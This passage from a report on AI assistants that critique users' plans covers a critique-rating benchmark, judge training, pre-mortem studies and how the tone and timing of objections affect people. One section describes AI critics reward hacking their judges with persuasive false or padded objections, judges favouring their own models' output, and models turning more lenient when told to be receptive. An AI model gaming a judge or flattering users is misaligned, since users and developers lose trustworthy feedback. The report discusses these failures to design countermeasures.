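| Dead weight | How much of it has no bearing on the position |
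| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one fault |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

To set the overall rating, raters first multiply centrality by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique defeats. Suppose someone has two independent reasons to expect a result. Each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would be enough, so the chance of the result is 75%. Refuting one reason lowers it to 50%, a fall of one-third, so attacking that reason has a centrality of about 0.33. If the attack only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and it defeats about a sixth of the position. Raters then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and padding. A perfect refutation in a confused and mistaken critique might get 0.5.

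One example in the dataset is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is plausible but wrong, because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, and you can report a belief without sharing it. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise hides the "ought", because anyone who calls all of her beliefs true is endorsing her moral beliefs too. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques target something essential to the argument, so they have the same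 centrality, but only the second succeeds.

The rubric is also useful to designers who don't use the dataset. A complaint that a position "does not justify its claims" gets no credit for strength unless it identifies a specific flaw. An appeal to what most experts think also gets no credit for strength.

#### How far the ratings can be trusted

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. To check the ratings, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments, then spent seven to eight hours discussing them. Cooper and colleagues reported in 2025 that most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less, but three remained large. Differences in how people read a text caused more trouble than differences in their philosophical views. The raters work closely together, so a more varied group might agree less.

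Rating a short argument this way takes about 5 to 15 minutes, so the dataset's 2,140 ratings would take roughly 180 to 535 hours even if every text were short.

#### Model scores

According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A score of 100 would mean that the model's ratings rose and fell exactly in line with the experts', and 0 would mean no relation. Because the experts' ratings are noisy, the highest achievable score is estimated at about 85.

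In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues give LMCA 60% of the index's weight and tests of logical consistency and decision theory 20% each. On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. That score requires at least 56 on LMCA, even with full marks on the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as well below the ceiling, and loosely expect models to start approaching it around August 2027. These results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

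A model can score high on correlation even if its ratings are inaccurate. One that rated every critique 0.3 too high could still score 100. If a reviewer used that model and showed users only objections rated above 0.7, it would let many poor ones through, so its designer should first compare the model's ratings with experts' ratings of similar objections. Inaccurate ratings were a real problem in 2025, when only a few of the best models had a smaller average squared error than if they had given every critique the dataset's average rating.

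### Rating critiques and writing them

LMCA currently scores models only on how well they judge critiques. A model could be good at recognising a strong objection and still fail to think of one.

The dataset can also test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new argument against a position, and another rates it after reading the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing arguments against the same position. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate and hope to add writing to the index, but writing does not count towards the scores yet.

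There are some signs that writing critiques is the weaker skill. Models wrote about half of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version, and these were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues noticed that models sometimes made a correct point, apparently by accident, then showed in the next sentences that they hadn't understood it. However, the researchers deliberately picked many critiques that AI judges disagreed about, and the models that wrote them are now old.

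A good judge can make up for a poor critique writer, since an assistant could draft ten objections, rate them and show the user the best two. But this fails if the judge overrates fluent nonsense. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* found this problem in Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. Among critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, Qwen gave a score of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written ones, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. Some of this gap arises because the dataset's builders favoured model-written critiques that AI judges might overrate.

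Suppose two of ten draft objections are good, and the judge passes 80% of the good ones and 29% of the weak ones. On average, it will pass 1.6 good objections and 2.3 weak ones, so about six in ten of the objections that reach the user will be weak.

Training helped a great deal. The model had to give each critique a digit from 0 to 9, and its rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. If the training had only matched this average to the expert's rating, the model could have reached a 5 by splitting its bets between 1 and 9. Instead, the target was a bell curve around the expert's rating r, with each digit d getting a weight proportional to

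exp(−(d − r)² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the curve. A digit close to the expert's rating therefore cost the model much less than a distant one.

After training, the model scored none of the very weak critiques at 0.9 or higher. It also got better at ranking critiques, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. The improvement held when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases. One of the five training sets had only 343 critiques, which is encouraging for a company that could pay experts to rate a few hundred objections to business plans. The experiment doesn't show whether a judge trained on philosophy would also work on business plans.

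### Rewards that produce bad critics

Once a judge works well, the natural next step is to train a critic to score highly with it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* warns that critics will probably exploit the judge instead of reasoning better, a problem known as reward hacking.

A critic may learn to make persuasive but false objections. This can happen if it is rewarded whenever the user changes their mind, because a harmful reversal then gets the same reward as a helpful one. It can also happen if the people or models rating the critic can't recognise a bad argument. In the debate experiments by Khan and colleagues, more persuasive advocates made AI judges less accurate when nobody argued the other side, and a lone critic also has no opponent to point out its false claims. One remedy is to let a second model defend the work before anyone grades the objection. Another is to include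 plenty of sound work in the training set and penalise the critic for attacking it.

A model trained to write critiques may also learn to raise many trivial faults. In the LMCA rubric, adding nine bad arguments to one good one usually doesn't change the product of centrality and strength, so a critic rewarded only for that product would lose nothing by padding its critique. Rewarding correctness alone would encourage nitpicking, because an irrelevant remark can still be correct.

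A better reward would take account of how much each objection matters and charge for mistakes. Say an objection earns v, the share of the argument it defeats, if it is sound, and costs λ if it is not. With a probability q of being sound, it is worth raising only if

qv > λ(1 − q), or q > λ / (v + λ).

With λ set to 1, an objection that would defeat the whole argument is worth raising if it is more than 50% likely to be sound, while one that would defeat only a tenth of it has to be at least 91% likely. If λ is zero, the critic should raise every objection it can find. The right value depends on the stakes and on how much attention false alarms take.

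The judge may also favour output from models like itself. Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that preference would reward a critic for writing like the judge and mark down a person's sharper objection. Developers should therefore use a judge from a different family of models, mix in human-written critiques, and have people check a sample of the ratings. Users face the same problem if an assistant helped to write the plan they want reviewed, and they should probably have another company's model review it.

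## Running a pre-mortem with an assistant

In a pre-mortem, unlike in the methods described so far, the user looks for faults first, by imagining that the plan has already failed and explaining why. An assistant can then add causes the user missed, keep the list of causes, and check the arithmetic. Businesses have used pre-mortems for years, and researchers have tested them several times, but almost always without AI.

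### Klein's procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gives these steps for a project team that has just heard the plan:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally be too polite or too cautious to mention.
3. Each person reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the team has recorded them all.
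4. The project manager later goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In an ordinary review, the leader asks what might go wrong, and anyone who answers at length can look disloyal. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team to assume the project has failed and asks everyone to explain why, so pointing out problems is part of the task. Klein also thinks that explaining an event as if it had already happened, which is called prospective hindsight, helps people come up with causes.

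One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners new algorithms for air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kick-off meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In another example, a company executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired.

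Klein chose these stories to illustrate the method, so they can't show how often it works. In them, only people inside the organisation knew the useful facts, so an assistant could not have supplied them unless somebody had told it.

### What the 30% figure measured

Klein cites one paper, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He says it found that prospective hindsight made people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Others have since repeated the figure as a 30% gain in the accuracy of forecasts or the quality of decisions.

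The paper supports neither version. *The premortem*, an online chapter reviewing the evidence, explains that people listed about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had definitely happened than when they imagined it might happen. Mitchell and colleagues did not assess whether the reasons were good.

Someone who would have listed 10 causes of failure might therefore list 13. That raises recall only if at least one of the extra three is a real fault that the first 10 missed. If all three are far-fetched, they only lower precision. A longer list also doesn't make anyone better at predicting whether the plan will fail.

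There is fairly good evidence that pre-mortems lower confidence, and some evidence that they help people find important risks. There is very little evidence that they improve results.

### Effects on confidence

ISCRAM's *Book of Abstracts*, from a 2010 conference on crisis response, summarises a direct test of the pre-mortem by Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins. They asked 178 people to assess a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Each participant did a pre-mortem, critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or was in a baseline group.

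*The premortem* found that the pre-mortem lowered confidence more than any of the other methods, and about twice as much as either kind of list. When participants then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. This may only be because their confidence had fallen the most, but writing down a remedy may also reassure people whether or not the remedy would work.

The plan was never tested in an epidemic, so there is no way to tell whether the lower confidence was more accurate. If a plan has an 80% chance of working and its owner is 80% confident, a pre-mortem that lowers their confidence to 60% makes their calibration worse.

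Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* found a similar drop with a more mundane plan, a university giving everyone five days to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. The effect was large, at 0.81 standard deviations.

In a second experiment with 43 students, those who did the pre-mortem alone lost about as much confidence as those who did it in groups. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Still, the result is mildly encouraging for pre-mortems with an assistant, which will usually involve one user rather than a team.

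The largest studies give more reason for caution. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball play-offs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or predicted how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise.

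Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and it made no difference to whether they acted to improve their results, for instance by doing more research or updating a prediction.

A basketball result is outside a fan's control, so some of those explanations were fair. But the comparison between groups is worrying because it suggests the exercise itself led people to name causes they could do nothing about. Someone who concludes that "it could always rain" is less confident but no better prepared. An assistant could counter this by asking which causes the user could have prevented.

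### Effects on plans and results

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) compared pre-mortems with brainstorming in an experiment that *The premortem* describes in detail. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two methods. Every team had 45 minutes to find risks in the same project, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

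Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method a team had used. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. Pre-mortem teams found significantly more of these risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check whether teams had found the serious risks that the original planners had missed. Pre-mortem teams did better on this too. Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring recall of faults that turned out to be real. However, it used only one scenario and probably about 20 teams, and nobody built the fuse with the suggested changes.

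*Premortem light* (2016) provides the best evidence on how pre-mortems affect results. In its experiment, 48 trainee officers at Michigan Tech worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors, and they took no longer overall.

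This is encouraging because the teams carried out their plans. But they found out within minutes whether a plan had worked, and they could fix most problems themselves. Someone opening a business has to wait much longer and depends on customers, builders and a landlord.

People can also find a problem and not change the plan. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (*Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 2023) followed ten teams (68 members) who did pre-mortems early in a year-long project to make a video game. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One common reason was that the game was too complex, for instance because it had too many levels, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

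The most enthusiastic verdict comes from EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US nuclear and energy sites. It reviewed 39 real pre-mortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site and concluded that the technique was far better at bringing out risks. The review is useful evidence that organisations can keep the practice going, but it carries less weight than a controlled experiment because the reviewers were recommending a method their own colleagues had adopted.

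### A procedure for an assistant

The weak point in these studies is the step from a list of causes to a better plan, so an assistant should be strictest there. The following procedure keeps Klein's main idea and adds steps for a single user. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Define failure.** The user states the plan, a date and what would count as failure, then gives a percentage for their confidence that the plan will succeed.
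2. **Announce the failure.** The assistant writes something like "It is December 2027 and the second café has closed after losing money. What happened?" It should not soften this to "what could happen?".
3. **Let the user write first.** The user spends a few minutes listing causes. The assistant prompts for any they would be embarrassed to mention to a partner or an investor, but offers none of its own.
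4. **Add missing causes.** A second copy of the model, which has seen the plan but not the user's list, writes its own. The assistant removes duplicates and shows the user what is left.
5. **Estimate probabilities.** The user says how likely each cause is and whether it would be enough to sink the plan by itself.
6. **Attach a warning sign and a change.** For each serious cause, the user names something they would notice early and changes the plan to make the failure less likely or less costly.
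7. **Restate confidence.** The user gives a new figure after listing the causes and another after changing the plan.

The user goes first because people who see an AI's answer early tend to adopt it, as the experiments on committing to a judgment showed, and because only the user knows that the head baker is about to resign. The second copy works separately, much as Klein's team members do, because a model that has seen the user's list may just elaborate on it.

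In the last step, the assistant asks for the user's confidence twice to guard against the rebound seen in the flu experiment. If the figure drops from 80% to 55% and then climbs back to 80%, the assistant should ask which change to the plan justifies the 25-point increase, and should not accept an answer as vague as "I'll keep an eye on costs."

Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a set of instructions for AI agents, also assigns each main cause a person to watch it and a condition for abandoning the plan. It makes sense to set that condition early because people find it harder to stop once they have spent money. A US weather service handout on Klein's method, *pre mortem*, recommends dealing with the two or three greatest concerns first and reviewing the list every three or four months. An assistant with a calendar could remind the user when each review is due.

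### The café plan

The café owner from the earlier example is 80% confident that the second shop will make money. Asked to imagine that it failed and explain why, the owner writes that the builders used up the savings, no good manager could be found, and the landlord raised the rent before signing. The assistant adds that the council may have refused permission, or that the shop may have drawn fewer than the 161 customers a day it needs to make a profit.

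Each of these would be enough to stop the plan working. The owner thinks all five are unlikely and gives each a 10% chance, so each of the five necessary steps has a 90% chance of going well. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all go well is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

That is well below 80%. Five equally likely, independent steps would each need a probability of about 96% to give 80% overall. People often miss this because each step sounds safe on its own.

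The steps may be linked, though, so the assistant shouldn't tell the owner that the estimate is wrong. A good manager might attract more customers, for example. The overall chance of success could be as high as 90% if all the failures tended to happen together, and would be 50% if no two ever did. The owner's 80% is possible only if the links are strong, so the assistant should ask why the owner thinks they are.

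The assistant then asks what the owner based the 10% chance of too few customers on. The owner admits that the forecast of 180 a day is a guess and raises the chance to 30%. The overall chance of success falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.7, or about 46%. The owner's estimates now also contradict each other whether or not the risks are independent. A plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely necessary step, so the owner can't consistently be 70% sure of enough customers and 80% sure of a profit.

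| Cause of failure | Listed by | Chance | Early warning sign | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builders used up the savings | Owner | 10% | The first stage runs over budget | Agree a fixed price |
| No good manager | Owner | 10% | No suitable applicant two months before opening | Start training someone at the first café |
| Landlord raised the rent | Owner | 10% | The draft lease keeps being delayed | Spend nothing on design until the rent is in writing |
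| Council refused permission | Assistant | 10% | Neighbours object | Apply before signing the lease |
| Too few customers | Assistant | 30% | The nearby kiosk is quiet on weekday mornings | Run a stall for a week before signing |

The owner also decides not to sign if results from the stall suggest fewer than 161 customers a day. If the stall does well enough to lower the risk back to 10%, the estimate returns to 59%. Whether 59% is good enough depends on how much the owner could gain or lose, which the pre-mortem does not establish.

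Only causes that would make the plan fail belong in the multiplication. Failing to share staff would reduce the second shop's profit but not eliminate it, so counting staff sharing as a sixth necessary step would make the plan look worse than it is.

### The lack of trials with AI

There appear to be no published trials in which people used an AI assistant to run a pre-mortem. Product on Purpose, which offers a tool for this, acknowledges that all its evidence comes from people working without an AI assistant. Nobody knows whether users take an imagined failure as seriously from a chatbot as from a person, or whether they write fewer causes of their own when they know the chatbot will add the ones they missed.

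*Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?* (2025), a small interview study of people who used ChatGPT to plan long-term tasks in their lives, suggests a need for systems that take better account of failure and change. The participants were already keen to try AI, and the study relied on their own accounts, so it cannot show whether such a system would help.

The closest experiment is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), in which 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first showed its plan for the work. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, some did both, and some did neither.

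The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Asking both questions was no better, and possibly worse.

A "what if" question changes one step of a plan, whereas a pre-mortem declares the whole plan a failure. The participants were also checking a machine's plan rather than one they had made and were attached to. Even so, the result gives designers a reason to be cautious about pre-mortems, because an imaginative exercise can feel more useful than a plain question about assumptions but do less good. A trial of an AI-run pre-mortem should include that plain question as a comparison.

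*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the pre-mortem to a model's own reasoning. Before writing an answer, the model lists the harms it might cause, works out the consequences and sets limits on the answer. On prompts about professional ethics in medicine, finance and law, this lowered the average harmfulness of answers from one small model, Qwen-3-8B, from 3.12 to 2.02 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.39 for an ordinary safety instruction. The method is meant to make a model's answers safer rather than to find faults in a user's plan.

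### When to use a pre-mortem instead of direct attack

A pre-mortem suits a plan that has a definite future outcome and that the user can still change. Opening a shop, hiring a manager and moving house all qualify. The best time to run one is after the user has picked an option but before they commit to it.

A pre-mortem may also suit people who take criticism badly. A reviewer that says "your customer forecast is a guess" tells the owner they made a mistake. An owner who writes "too few people came in" makes nearly the same point without conceding anything. The owner has now written a list of the plan's weaknesses and may want to defend that list. This is a reason to expect less resistance, but none of these studies measured resistance.

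Some of the benefit Klein described doesn't apply to a single user, who has no boss in the room to fear. The pre-mortem still protects against being too attached to the plan. For a team, an assistant could collect everyone's suggested causes of failure privately and show them without names, although the juniors in the Korean experiment felt less safe when an AI passed on their objections as its own.

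A pre-mortem is a poor way to settle a dispute about facts. Suppose the owner and a business partner disagree about whether sales rose because a competitor closed. If they imagine that the new shop has failed, the partner will blame weak demand, the owner will blame bad luck, and neither will change their mind. They would do better to compare the sales records from before and after the closure.

Long lists of remote risks are another problem, and a model can produce one in seconds. If 20 independent risks could each sink the plan and each has a 2% chance, the plan has a 67% chance of survival. At 5% each, the chance is 36%. Few people can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 5% one, so the combined estimate is almost meaningless. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed in 1994 that people judge an outcome more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. A detailed list can therefore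 frighten a user out of a sound plan even if every item is true.

Finally, a convincing failure story isn't evidence that a plan is bad, just as an objection isn't when it comes from a devil's advocate that always objects. None of these studies counted how many people gave up good plans and how many gave up bad ones. The exercise also covers only the risks of going ahead. If the owner is thinking of dropping the second café, the assistant should run the exercise on that choice too: "It is December 2027, and you regret staying with one shop. What happened?"

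## Choosing the number, form, tone and timing of objections

A correct objection can still be presented badly, so a designer has to decide how many objections to show, whether to word them as statements or questions, how blunt to be, and when to raise them. Many of the studies on these choices are small, and several tested advice or feedback rather than objections to someone's reasoning.

### Number

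People judge more fairly when something makes them think about how they could be wrong. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 people on how they weigh new evidence about a social issue and how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Most people probably think they are being fair already, so that instruction gives them nothing new to do. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) later found that a suggested figure influenced experts' estimates less if the experts had first listed arguments against the figure.

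Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found in *When Debiasing Backfires* that asking people for many counter-reasons can increase hindsight bias rather than reduce it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think after an event that it had been likely all along. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and most of them learned who had won. Some then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the larger experiment, 79 students estimated how likely the winner's victory would have seemed beforehand.

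| What students did | Probability given to the winner |
|---|---|
| Did not learn the result (rated one side's chances) | 48% |
| Learned the result and listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned the result and were asked for two alternatives | 54% |
| Learned the result and were asked for ten alternatives | 68% |

Trying to list ten alternatives made the actual result seem more inevitable. The difference between listing two and listing none was not significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence against asking for ten than for asking for two.

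Students found it much harder to list ten ways the war could have gone differently, and seem to have concluded that there couldn't be many. Two related papers support this explanation. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, considering other outcomes also backfired when people merely contracted their brow muscles while doing so. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, listing 12 alternatives did not backfire when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

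If the difficulty of producing reasons causes the problem, an assistant that supplies them should mostly avoid it. Michaela Wänke and colleagues reported in 1996 that having to write many arguments made them less convincing to the people who wrote them, but not to others who only read them. The risk remains when the assistant asks the user for reasons. "Give me ten ways this could fail" is a poor prompt because a user who gets stuck at six may decide the plan is safe. It is better to ask for two or three and to add that running out of ideas may only mean the user doesn't know enough yet.

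Users may still act on a longer list of criticisms from someone else. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), trainee teachers received feedback from a language model, an expert or another trainee. The model pointed out the most mistakes, and the trainees adopted the largest share of its suggestions. Only the quality of the feedback significantly predicted whether they adopted it. But correcting a piece of work is easier than giving up a plan, so people may be less willing to accept a long list of objections to a decision.

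A better reason for a short list is that later objections are usually weaker. Suppose a reviewer's best three objections have an 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being sound, and the next five have a 30% chance each. If the user sees only the first three, an average of 2.1 (70%) will be sound. If the user sees all eight, an average of 3.6 (45%) will be. The extra five therefore add 1.5 sound objections and 3.5 unsound ones. That may be worthwhile before an expensive decision that the user can't reverse. For most other decisions, showing three objections and offering the rest on request seems a sensible default, although none of these studies compared three with eight.

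### Form

*Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an AI should explain a logical flaw or ask about it. The 204 participants judged whether statements were logically sound. People who received questions spotted flawed statements more often than those who received explanations or no feedback. The AI was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a question misleads people.

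In a more recent experiment, hints phrased as questions did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge 40 factual claims, with the option of requesting a hint in one of eight styles and then changing their answer. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points. Questions took people 18 seconds longer per claim than a plain statement of the evidence. Each style was tested on a different set of only five claims, so differences between the claims may explain some of the results, and Sabouri and colleagues call the study exploratory.

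The two tasks differed in what people needed to know. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, a question could point people to a flaw in the statement itself. One of the questions in the later experiment was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?", which is little help to someone who doesn't know. A reasonable rule is for the assistant to ask when the user has the answer and to state the objection when the assistant has it. A café owner knows whether the staff have agreed to work evenings, so the assistant should ask. If the assistant has found that three cafés on the street have closed, it should say so.

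Phrasing a guess as a question may also be safer than stating it. People tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the truth effect. *“Questioning” the truth effect* (Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini, 2025) found in three experiments that phrasing information as questions weakened this effect but did not remove it. "Could the landlord raise the rent?" is therefore less likely to make a user believe the rent will rise than "The landlord will raise the rent", but it can still have some influence.

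A hint falls between asking a question and stating the objection. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared several kinds of assistant in a study of 85 participants. Guided hints produced the largest learning gains without a matching rise in frustration. People who used a standard assistant felt they understood the material well but learned the least. Hints suit someone who wants to get better at spotting faults, but someone who has to sign a lease this afternoon needs the objection itself.

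#### General and domain-specific prompts

An objection that would fit any plan is easy to dismiss. Peer reviewers in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) complained that an AI gave generic comments on their reviews, such as "add more references". Some ignored its feedback altogether.

von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, argue that an assistant should draw its challenges from the user's field. They describe two prototypes. ArtBot discusses works of art, and might ask whether a viewer's interpretation changes on learning that the artist worked during a revolution. Privy helps people who build AI products to look for privacy risks, using established lists of such risks. Both also require users to write down their own thoughts before getting more help.

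The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Thirteen people tested ArtBot, and 12 tested each of two versions of Privy. The researchers did not compare either tool with one that asked general questions such as "Why?", and they say that the idea's superiority is speculation. A designer with no list of typical faults for a field could start with Walton's critical questions, which at least fit the type of argument.

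### Tone

Reactance is the resistance people feel when they sense that someone is pushing or judging them. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured it in 158 people who imagined that they were about to ignore good advice, for instance by buying a large television when they had decided to save money. They told a chatbot their intention, and it replied in one of three styles:

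- **Direct:** It told them what they should not do and what to do instead.
- **Polite:** It suggested an alternative, with phrases such as "have you considered".
- **Verbal leakage:** It let a blunt opinion slip, hesitated and corrected itself, for example by calling the television "a, um, less necessary" purchase.

| Average rating from 1 to 7, except the last row | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
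|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Responses expressing an intention to change | 11% | 33% | 22% |

One person who got the direct version wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", while admitting that it was right. Some people found the polite version bland, and one said, "I would probably just forget about it." Verbal leakage, or faked slips of the tongue, was more surprising than politeness, but participants did not rate it significantly better at making them stop and think, and some found it rude. A reviewer therefore has little reason to use it.

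The scenarios were imaginary, so nobody knows whether the people who said they would change their plans would have done so. The direct chatbot also gave orders without reasons. The experiment shows that people dislike commands, but they may not mind plain criticism. For example, "Your estimate comes from a single evening" is blunt but leaves the decision to the user.

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing tone alone in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Their 200 participants each compared pairs of replies to people who had asked an online forum whether they had behaved badly. The replies in each pair both said they had, but one was the original and the other was a more receptive rewrite, which acknowledged the asker's view, pointed out common ground and used gentler wording.

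Participants rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. For replies written by AI models, which were already fairly receptive, the gain was only 0.13 points. Participants who agreed that the asker was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions of human comments, so sympathy for the asker doesn't explain the result. They expected the asker to be more likely to listen to these versions, but the study did not test whether askers did.

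#### Softening the wording without softening the verdict

Asking a model to be more receptive can also make it more lenient. Isley and colleagues gave models the same conflicts in two forms, once from the user's point of view and once as a neutral account. They then calculated

S = P(more lenient to the user) + ½ P(same verdict),

where P is the share of cases and "more lenient" means that the model blamed the user less when the user told the story. A score of 0.5 means no overall tilt. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be receptive raised its score from 0.47 to 0.56. At 0.56, the cases in which telling the story themselves helped users outnumbered those in which it hurt them by 12 percentage points. Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 0.49 to 0.54.

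The scores barely changed, to 0.48 and 0.50, when the models first wrote their judgment and then reworded it. A reviewer should therefore decide on its objections first and adjust the tone in a separate step. It should also compare the two versions, because about 2% of the rewritten human comments in the study did not keep the original verdict.

Hedges such as "perhaps" make criticism easier to take, but they need care because users also read them as a sign of how sure the reviewer is. If a spreadsheet counts the same income twice, "there may be an issue with the income" is polite but misleading. A better version is "The income appears twice, in rows 4 and 19. The rest of the sheet adds up."

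### Timing and persistence

An objection should come after the user has committed to a view, for the reasons given earlier, but before they consider the work finished. One participant in *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* disliked getting criticism after completing a draft: "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again." An assistant could watch for the right moment, as Córdova and colleagues' assistant did with its scoring threshold, or ask before the user starts the final version.

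*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested criticism halfway through a task. Forty-five design students were asked to improve a website for reporting problems such as potholes. After 20 to 30 minutes, 15 students reflected alone, 15 followed written guidance on conflicts between the people affected by the design, and 15 received four objections from an AI agent, each from the viewpoint of someone affected. Those students marked which objections were useful and which parts of the design they did or did not want the agent to challenge. The agent then posted four more objections, and all the students revised their designs.

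| Average per student | Reflected alone | Written guidance | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
| Changed their design thinking (1 to 7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students who faced the agent edited significantly more ideas than those who reflected alone. One student had planned to merge duplicate reports automatically. After the agent objected that residents might feel the site was discounting their efforts, the student chose to add each person's name to the existing report instead.

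But the agent did not lead to significantly more editing than the written guidance, which is far simpler to provide. The study also did not measure whether the edited designs were better. Han and Martelaro call their findings exploratory, and with 15 students in each group, the true effects may be smaller than those reported.

Users who can steer the objections may protect the ideas that most need a challenge. Eleven of the 15 students put some of their existing ideas off limits, including plans to use AI or a chatbot. A reviewer could respect these limits except when it finds a fault that would change the decision.

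The agent's tone was deliberately adversarial, yet students gave it an average of 5.13 out of 7 for enjoyment. One student said they ignored the aggression and concentrated on the information. Another felt discouraged because the agent criticised "every aspect I think of". This student might have coped better with fewer objections or a gentler tone, but the study did not vary either.

It also had just two rounds and did not compare them with one, so it provides little evidence about how long a reviewer should keep disagreeing. Because of the truth effect, an assistant that repeats an objection five times may persuade the user through familiarity, without adding any evidence. It would be fairer to raise the objection once, respond to the user's reply, and then list the objection as unresolved. The assistant can return to it if new information turns up or the user is about to commit.

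### Differences between users

Some people enjoy resistance from an assistant and others dislike it. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers AI-generated ideas in deliberately awkward forms. The tool hid every second word, displayed the text slowly or turned the idea into a cryptic metaphor. One designer found the metaphors freeing, because "It didn't give me the answer, so I had to make it." Another said, "I don't like it at all. It's just annoying."

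The study had only six participants, so it can only suggest that tolerance varies. Everyone met the conditions in the same order, so tiredness may explain why one designer gave up on the metaphors, which came last. A garbled idea is also very different from a clear objection. Still, the designer who found the tool annoying had copied the AI's ideas word for word when they were easy to read. If that pattern is common, the users who most need a reviewer will be the most likely to switch it off.

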